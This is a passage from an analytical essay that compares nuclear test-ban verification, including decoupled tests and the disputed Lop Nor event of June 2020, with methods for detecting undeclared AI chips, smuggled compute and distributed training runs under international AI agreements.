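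The method was also harder to fool than first motion, because switching a few wires at a station does not change the size of a wave. But the surface waves of a small explosion may be too weak to detect above the noise. Researchers who compared Nevada tests with Nevada earthquakes in 1971 found that the method still worked below magnitude 4, with a gap of about 0.8 magnitude units (a factor of six) between the two groups. Their report did not become public for several years.

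The idea came just too late for the negotiators. The Berkner panel had pointed to surface waves in 1959, but Brune's paper did not appear until June 1963, a month before Harriman left for Moscow.

### What magnitude 4.75 meant

When the United States proposed a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75 in February 1960, American experts took it to mean about 19 or 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold the following month, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. Seismologists have since used data from many more explosions to work out what yield that magnitude represents, which depends on where the bomb goes off.

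| Source of the formula | Formula (Y in kilotons) | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of 1 kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, about 1960 | m = 3.9 + 2/3 log Y | about 19 kilotons | 3.90 |
| Nevada, wet tuff (published 1981) | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons | 3.92 |
| Main Soviet site, eastern Kazakhstan (published 1992) | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons | 4.45 |

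Explosions of the same yield can send waves of different strength to distant stations, because the rock around the bomb passes on more or less of its energy and the rock deeper down weakens the waves more or less along the way. The threshold would therefore have allowed American tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada, but Soviet tests of only up to about 2.5 kilotons at their main site.

The table shows that the American estimate for 1 kiloton in the 1959 dispute was almost exactly right for Nevada. But verifying a treaty would have meant detecting secret tests in the Soviet Union, and at the Soviet site even Riznichenko's figure of 4.2, which the Americans thought far too optimistic, was too low.

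There were hints of this at the time. On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported that it had shaken the ground as much as 5 kilotons would have under the conditions of Rainier. Albert Latter said he did not accept the claim, because the Russians had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales now think it was about right, since both explosions would have had a magnitude of around 4.5. Latter's demand for details was reasonable, but his distrust also kept him from accepting correct information that favoured a treaty.

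The Kazakh formula gives an explosion of a given size a higher magnitude than the 1960 formula did, so fewer earthquakes are large enough to be confused with it. By the 1960 formula and the old earthquake counts, about 750 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1-kiloton explosion. By the Kazakh formula and the revised counts, the figure is about 60 or 70. The comparison is rough because many Soviet earthquakes occur in Kamchatka and the Kuriles, where a bomb might register differently. Romney's other estimates were also too pessimistic. He estimated that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year, but the later figure is about 7,500. He thought the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but seismologists would now say 3 to 3.5.

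### Was the capability there by the late 1960s?

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. They argue that the network would have worked down to about magnitude 3 instead of the stated goal of 4, about a tenfold improvement.

Their best evidence is a later study, by Lynn Sykes and colleagues, of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 and above. The seismologists could identify 90 percent of these as earthquakes from position alone, because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. They classified all the rest by comparing surface waves with P-waves. By the formulas in the table, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to a yield of a little over 1 kiloton in eastern Kazakhstan and about 5 kilotons in Nevada.

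The verdict fits the threshold treaty of 1960 better than the draft of August 1962, which banned underground tests of every size. Richards and Zavales say that the worldwide network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia. The study also covers only explosions that nobody had tried to muffle. A 5-kiloton bomb in a full-sized salt cavity would have produced the seismic signal of a 71-ton explosion, about magnitude 3.6 by the Kazakh formula, which was too weak for the stations of the 1960s. The Geneva network might have recorded it if it really could detect magnitude 3, but a recording would have fallen far short of proving what caused the signal.

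Meanwhile, experience with cavities was making the threat of muffled tests look smaller. In September 1962 American engineers resumed a project to make a cavity for a muffled shot of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity itself, even though they did not have to hide the work.

Better detection did not revive the comprehensive ban. Governments returned to it briefly in the late 1970s and then not until 1994. If poor detection had been the main obstacle, the improvements of the 1960s should have brought them back sooner. The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs still wanted to test, and after 1963 they had a presidential promise, made as part of the safeguards, that they could.

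### The comprehensive treaty and the argument over smaller tests

The Conference on Disarmament, the standing multilateral forum in Geneva, produced the text of the comprehensive treaty in 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its International Monitoring System includes 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as the experts had recommended in 1958. Fifty send data continuously, and the other 120 send it on request. Richards and Zavales put the detection level at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Other stations record sound in the air and the oceans and collect radioactive particles and gases.

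The treaty also provides for foreign inspectors, but they cannot inspect any site until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the monitoring system, counts 187 states that have signed and 178 that have ratified. For the treaty to enter into force, 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Opponents said that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. By then, according to Burr and Montford, monitors could detect tests above 1 kiloton in any environment with "high probability". George W. Bush, then running for president, still attacked the treaty as impossible to verify or enforce.

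In a 2002 report on the technical questions, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged that the full network could detect and identify an ordinary explosion of about 100 tons in hard rock almost anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. It also judged that a tester who tried to hide an explosion could not be confident of success above 1 or 2 kilotons. The National Research Council found in a 2012 study that monitoring had improved substantially since then, but neither report led to another vote.

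The secret tests that people feared got smaller over forty years. In 1959 American officials thought the Geneva network could not reliably detect tests below 20 kilotons. In 1962 Nitze's panel expected the system in the new draft to detect tests in tuff down to between 1.5 and 3 kilotons, and Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below that limit. By 1999 the argument was mostly about tests under 1 kiloton.

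Some of this shift was legitimate. Under a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, some will always be too small to detect, and weapon designers can learn something from small ones. But a cheater also gains less from smaller explosions. An opponent of the treaty who finds a 1-kiloton loophole as alarming as a 20-kiloton one has to explain what the rival would learn from such small tests, which seismologists cannot determine.

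### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The latest accusation concerns even smaller explosions. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out secret nuclear tests. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes him as saying that China had "used decoupling" to hide its activities and had conducted one such test on 22 June 2020. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that he also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

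The CTBTO answered the same day. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the monitoring system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Later, more detailed analysis did not change this finding.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the State Department, gave more evidence. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports him saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles (720 km) away at Lop Nor, China's main test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

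Floyd then said in a second statement that the system had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from its data alone. The positions it published for them are about 60 km apart. Positions for such weak events are likely to be rough, so the distance may mean little, but two events do not fit easily with Yeaw's "singular explosion".

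Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios between different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. This comparison descends from methods of the 1960s. But Dando said the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so the event could still have been natural. The Polish Institute of International Affairs noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

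Even if the event was a nuclear test, its magnitude is a poor guide to its yield. If the device was packed tightly in rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons by the Kazakh formula and about 36 tons by the Nevada formula. Both figures are rough because the formulas come from much larger explosions. If the device was exploded in a cavity, which muffles the signal, the yield would be higher by a factor that depends on the cavity. Chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like chambers have muffled the signal by a factor of about 5 to 10, and the best result with a nuclear bomb, in salt, was about 70. The yield could therefore be anywhere from under 30 tons to about 2.5 kilotons. That range includes the American claim of hundreds of tons, but it is wide enough to include almost any claim about a small test.

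In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the network's data for 21 to 23 June. His method matches the record against the waveforms of 76 past events in the region, which can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. It found 30 weak events around Lop Nor in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin lists only one event for the whole period, with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 events occurred during the daytime and in places with known activity, which suggested mining and other industry.

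A computer detected Kitov's events, and no analyst had reviewed them. The search still shows that when detection improves faster than identification, more events are left to explain. A more sensitive method found 30 events instead of one, and each of the other 29 would need its own explanation. Kitov also thinks that a cavity of about 20 m radius could hide a 1-kiloton explosion. As evidence he cites the 1976 Soviet test at Azgir. He says stations abroad missed it, but some as far away as Canada recorded it.

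The old uncertainty has mostly gone for larger events. On 27 February 2022, an event of magnitude 4.8 struck near the Lop Nor site. In 1960 it would have been just above the proposed threshold and a prime candidate for an inspection. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The ten known Chinese tests at the site between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to a column by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The June 2020 event was about 140 times weaker than the smallest of these.

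Floyd pointed out that the treaty's ways of settling disputed claims apply only once it is in force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so neither can call for an inspection under it. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had been quietly holding talks about China's growing arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

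The United States has meanwhile gone back to experiments. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, says the explosion took place in a tunnel and links it to the accusation against China. American scientists had fired their first muffled charges for the same purpose 66 years earlier, in salt, during Project Cowboy.

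## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

A training run causes no tremor that another country could record, so a government that suspects a rival of training a forbidden model has to look for the chips, electricity, buildings and staff the run needs.

### Who argues that a rival could train in secret

In American politics, the usual argument against limits on AI is more about speed than secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, reports that technology lobbyists helped turn Congress against regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand China the lead. It quotes a senior legislator's fear that, with overly aggressive rules, "we'll wind up ceding ground to China." This is an objection to one country limiting itself, and it would hold even if China trained in the open. Secrecy matters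 only when someone proposes limits that bind both countries.

Much of the detailed argument that a state could evade such limits comes from people who want them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge it "likely feasible" for a state to hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, provided it has the chips. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an American-Chinese agreement to slow AI down. One commenter on the announcement suggested that if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power, and both governments knew it, each could "secretly defect"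 without the other finding out.

Teller worried about nuclear tests that lasted a fraction of a second and looked like earthquakes, while these writers worry that a forbidden training run will need fewer chips and less power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Together, these gains cut the power needed to reach a given level in a given time almost fivefold a year, so a 100-megawatt project would need only about 4 megawatts two years later.

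The usual reply is that a frontier training run still needs a great deal of hardware. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because developers cannot do without it. Efficiency improvements also help everyone, so whoever has the most chips can use them to go further. A cheat with few chips could therefore reach last year's frontier but would struggle to reach this year's. That is reassuring if the agreement is meant to stop a rival from getting ahead, but less so if it is meant to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level at all.

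### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues assume that each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared uses happened as described.
- Those uses obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
- The state had no large data centre, or scattered collection of chips, that it had left off the list.

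Inspectors can check the first three at places they know about. For the last, they have to search a whole country for undeclared compute, meaning chips that are neither reported nor monitored. A cheat will break the agreement wherever the checks are weaker. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent elsewhere, a cheat will build elsewhere, and the agreement's real detection rate is 30 percent.

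Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways of looking for violations, with a way round each.

| Method | What it looks for | How a state might evade it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground, release heat into a lake or the sea | Nothing from the suspect |
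| Whistleblowers | Insiders' knowledge | Keep the staff small and secretive | Nothing from the suspect |
| Energy monitoring | The power draw of a large cluster | Put the data centre inside a power station | Nothing from the suspect |
| Customs data | Surges in chip imports | Make chips at home, use older ones | Nothing from the suspect |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies | Nothing from the suspect |
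| Data-centre inspections | Chips present and their activity logs | Hide hardware, doctor the logs | The suspect's consent |
| Chip-factory inspections | Number and type of chips made | Hide a production line | The suspect's consent |
| Inspections of AI developers | Code, training records, interviews | Use an organisation not registered as a developer | The suspect's consent |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Alter the chip, fake its location | Rules for chip makers |
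| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Alter its built-in software, spread the run out | Rules for chip makers |

Nobody has tried most of these methods, or the ways to evade them, on AI. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring "unproven in practice" and recommend that future researchers try to evade the methods to see which attempts succeed. Like the Berkner panel's 1959 list of tricks, the table mostly describes untested ideas, whereas Sterling and Azgir provided measurements.

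### Buildings, heat and power

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. Commercial images can show objects less than a metre across, so they reveal cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and infrared cameras pick up the heat that the chips give off. Analysts have used commercial images to spot new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish, and as one method among several for monitoring an agreement.

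Smaller sites are harder to identify. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. When they wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and over 80 percent of data centre power went to work other than AI. An analyst who found a warm building with large cooling units would not know whether it held AI chips or a bank's records. Seismologists in 1958 had a similar problem telling whether small tremors came from nuclear tests or earthquakes.

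A power reading would be more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. At the same rate of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier, on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, would need about 35 megawatts. A data centre that drew only 3.5 megawatts over those 100 days could have done about a tenth of the run on such chips. One that drew 35 megawatts could have done all of it, but could also have been hosting websites. This is rather like first motion, where a downward start ruled out a bomb but an upward start did not prove that there had been one.

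A state could also power the chips without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. One such reactor could run all 29,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts, though it would be hard. The state could also split the training run among several buildings, each too small to attract notice.

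Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, news reports, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if inspectors used them well. They think these methods could also help indirectly. A state that hid a data centre under the sea to avoid detection would need one of the few firms that know how to build one there, and somebody at that firm might talk.

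### Why Scher and Thiergart would count chips instead

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement should mainly track the chips themselves, because searching for buildings is a weak method and because the agreement concerns AI chips, which most data centres don't have. Inspecting every data centre above 5 megawatts would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of places, including some that run a government's classified networks, and inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside. Khrushchev objected to foreign inspectors partly because of what else they would see on the way, and counting chips would avoid some of that exposure.

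Their strongest reason is that very few factories, fewer than 20 by their estimate, can make the chips. Inspectors at a factory could estimate its maximum output from its floor space and the number of its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Officials would then follow each chip to a declared data centre, where cameras and visits would confirm that it stayed. Later chips might report their own location by answering messages from computers in known places, since a quick answer means that the chip is nearby. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers.

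Inspectors tracking chips can start from the number a factory made and subtract the ones they have located. Seismologists had no such total to work from, since nobody can say how many earthquakes the Soviet Union should have had in 1959. Customs records alone cannot provide the total for a country with its own chip factories, so Wasil and colleagues pair them with factory inspections. China has such factories, as well as chip designers such as Huawei.

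The weak point is the chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could hide a 5,000-chip cluster, but this depends on the state having 5,000 chips that no one else can trace. American export controls have unintentionally tested how easily chips can escape control.

### What smuggling into China shows

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its most advanced chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have since moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

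Epoch began with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company that passed it on to China, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.

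The Megaspeed case shows on a small scale how chip tracking would work and what it would leave unknown. Comparing import records with an on-site count exposed a gap larger than the 29,000 chips in the example run, but did not reveal where the missing chips were or what they were being used for.

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch had to guess what share is detected. It chose a median of 25 percent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), with a range from 10 to 80 percent. For the same known cases, a 10 percent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate. Epoch then made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

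Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had already made an estimate for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had extended their figures to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
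| Epoch AI, from chips leaving legal trade | 2024 and 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 2024 and 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Epoch's combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate it combines because Epoch averaged them. That narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent, but some of the same chips are probably counted in both.

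The highest estimate of unidentified events from the Geneva experts of 1958 was five times their lowest, and Epoch's range is about as wide. Both estimates use an assumption to extrapolate from little data. The American count of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 turned out to be more than three times too high. Experts' ranges cover only the uncertainty they have thought of, so the truth can fall outside them if the experts share a bad assumption. For smuggled chips, the bad assumption, if there is one, is most likely the detection rate.

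The two numbers count different things, though. Nearly all the unidentified events of 1958 were earthquakes, while every smuggled chip was a breach of American law. The known smuggling cases are therefore far easier to identify, and the uncertainty is about the ones nobody has noticed. The smuggling figure could also be corrected differently, because a single successful prosecution can expose years of earlier shipments, whereas seismologists had to wait for better instruments and more earthquakes.

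Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, and dealers advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. A seller at one of the shops described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. A secret government project would not buy chips so openly, so a detection rate for this market is a poor guide to the rate for such a project. The smuggled chips also seem to have gone to many buyers, and a government that wanted them for one hidden training run would first have to collect them.

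Smuggled chips would not necessarily go undeclared under an agreement, since Beijing could list them with the rest. But Washington could not tell whether the list was complete. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Suppose the true total was the median estimate, nearly 1.9 million, and China declared 1.5 million. The declaration would fall within the estimated range, and China would have some 370,000 H100e undeclared, almost thirteen times the number in the example run.

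Epoch published its estimate at the end of April 2026, four months after the period it covers. A 100-day training run begun on smuggled chips in December would have finished by then. American officials had held up Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the matter public. Records of this kind can show that chips are missing, but possibly too late to weaken the adversary argument's fourth premise, that the other side would learn of the cheating only after the cheater had benefited.

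### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues trust human sources more than satellites. They count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies as three separate ways of checking an agreement, each of which could in principle reveal any kind of violation. All three would still work if a state split its chips among small sites, because using smaller buildings does not by itself reduce the number of people who know about the chips.

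Developing a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as the data centres' builders and maintenance staff. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 in 200 chance of revealing a secret project, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one of them did. The chance would be 22 percent for a team of 50 and above 99 percent for a team of 1,254.

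The weak assumption in this calculation is that each person's chance of talking is independent. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them, which lowers everyone's chance of talking at once. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case it paid $83 million to three people who had exposed the bank Merrill Lynch. They were reporting a company to their own government, whereas an engineer on a secret state project would be reporting the government to foreigners and might have no safe way to do it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that verifiers meet employees in person at regular intervals, so that a state cannot cut off contact. These meetings would reach staff at declared organisations, some of whom might have heard of colleagues who had moved elsewhere.

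Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared chips and data centres without the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a government may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing the source. The Kennedy administration had the same problem when it relied partly on secret intelligence to reduce the number of inspections it requested to seven.

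AI projects may also need fewer staff, because AI systems are taking over more of the programming and research that go into building new ones. A project that needed 50 engineers instead of 500 would be much easier to keep secret.

### How much Plan A expects to miss

*AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that its proposed search would find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan was released on 9 July and aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes the search in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records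 of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The plan assumes that a cheat would use the 1.5 percent of chips not found to train the most dangerous military AI it could.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that a state could declare. This is a share of what exists today, whereas 98.5 percent is a forecast of how well a search would go.

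If 660,000 H100e was 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, as Epoch's figures indicate, the whole stock was about 22 million and 1.5 percent of it was about 330,000. A cheat who held all of those chips could do the example run of 10^26 FLOP in nine days. If instead every country hid 1.5 percent of its own chips, China would hide about 28,000 H100e, and the same run would take a little over 100 days. Either way, the hidden chips could train a model at a level that many proposals would restrict.

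The worldwide share is also a poor guide to China. Nvidia's customer records can lead investigators to the first buyer, but smugglers used buyers who passed the chips on. Epoch's median estimate is that about a third of China's chips arrived this way. The search could easily reach 98.5 percent worldwide but fall well short of that in China, the country Americans most want to know about.

Plan A does not, however, depend on finding every undeclared chip and data centre. It calculates that a project limited to the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival could overcome. The monitored data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power, and the ratio would grow because they would receive all new chips. Both governments would also let their monitored models improve in step, so a hidden project would have to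 overtake models that were still improving. Plan A thus accepts that a rival could cheat undetected but denies that cheating would be worthwhile, which answers the third premise of the adversary argument but not the second.

The danger from hidden chips depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. If other developers keep training better models on 22 million monitored chips, a project with 330,000 hidden ones would be a small competitor. Under an agreement that stopped all frontier training, the same project would have no competition and might take the lead within months. Plan A would also help a hidden project by requiring researchers to publish their methods, which a cheat could then use without having to discover them. Plan A treats the decade as a deadline for the two governments to get what they want from the agreement.

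## Spreading a training run out, the AI counterpart of the big hole

Satellites and power records can reveal a building with 29,000 AI chips, but would be very unlikely to reveal the same chips spread across nearly two thousand rented rooms. Until recently this hardly mattered, because chips that far apart could not have trained one model together in a reasonable time. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips train one model but exchange updates rarely, has begun to change that, and could hide a training run much as a cavity hides a nuclear test.

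### Why the chips usually share a building

In the usual method, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Each group calculates how the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, should change to fit that batch. The groups then average these changes and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. They do this several times a second, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

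A correction is about as large as the model itself, so the traffic is heavy. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put it at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home connections uploading 60 megabits a second, a single exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. The whole run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

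Every group also has to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can halt them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

### Exchanging less, and less often

In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group starts with the same model and trains its own copy alone for many steps. It then sends the changes to its copy. The system averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it to every group. Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to a thirtieth.

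However, the copies drift apart in the meantime. Even if two copies each reach a good solution, their average may be worse than either.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind so far. About 20 groups, each with at least eight Nvidia chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and exchanged updates every 30 steps. To compress the updates, each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and carried the rest over to its next update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the group sent 896 bits instead of 131,072, which is the 146-fold compression the team reports. Combined with exchanging updates only every 30 steps, this cut traffic to about 1/4,400 of what ordinary training needs.

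The groups spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. But the published link speeds do not fit these times. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each group had to fetch the updates of up to 19 others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, that takes ten minutes. At 500 megabytes a second it takes about 75 seconds, so the limit may have been megabytes mislabelled as megabits. If so, the run needed links eight times faster than the paper states, which a data centre can easily provide but most homes cannot.

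The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did worse on some other tests, including one of everyday common sense (80.6 percent against 84.3). It was trained on about half as much text as Llama 2, but the two teams used different data, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that spreading the run out did not ruin the model, but leaves open how much better the same chips would have done in one building.

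| Run | Parameters | Chips | Computation (FLOP) | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | About 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/3,900 |

The table shows why people doubt that the method works at the frontier. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models. Their computation was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch thinks larger runs are technically feasible but doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. That is reassuring about volunteer runs,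 but a government could use chips it already has.

The newest runs have mostly been done under new conditions rather than at larger scale. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on chips whose owners joined and left freely, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a data centre. In October 2026, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* reported a run across three public supercomputers, two in Europe and one in the United States, but its model had only 0.6 billion parameters.

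Google has gone further, using links between its own data centres. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In separate experiments, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. In its technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the team found no loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also found that a run could mix two generations of chip and continue after losing a whole group of chips. Inspectors who found and closed one site would therefore not stop the run.

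### What it costs to scatter the chips

The more groups there are, the more their copies of the model differ. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss recurs with every eightfold increase, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times the computation of an ordinary run.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate what cheating would cost. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff proposed an international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman assumed that every site stays below the registration threshold and has an ordinary internet connection, and that the cheat has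 about two years.

| Run after losses from scattering (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run giving an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.4 × 10^24 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
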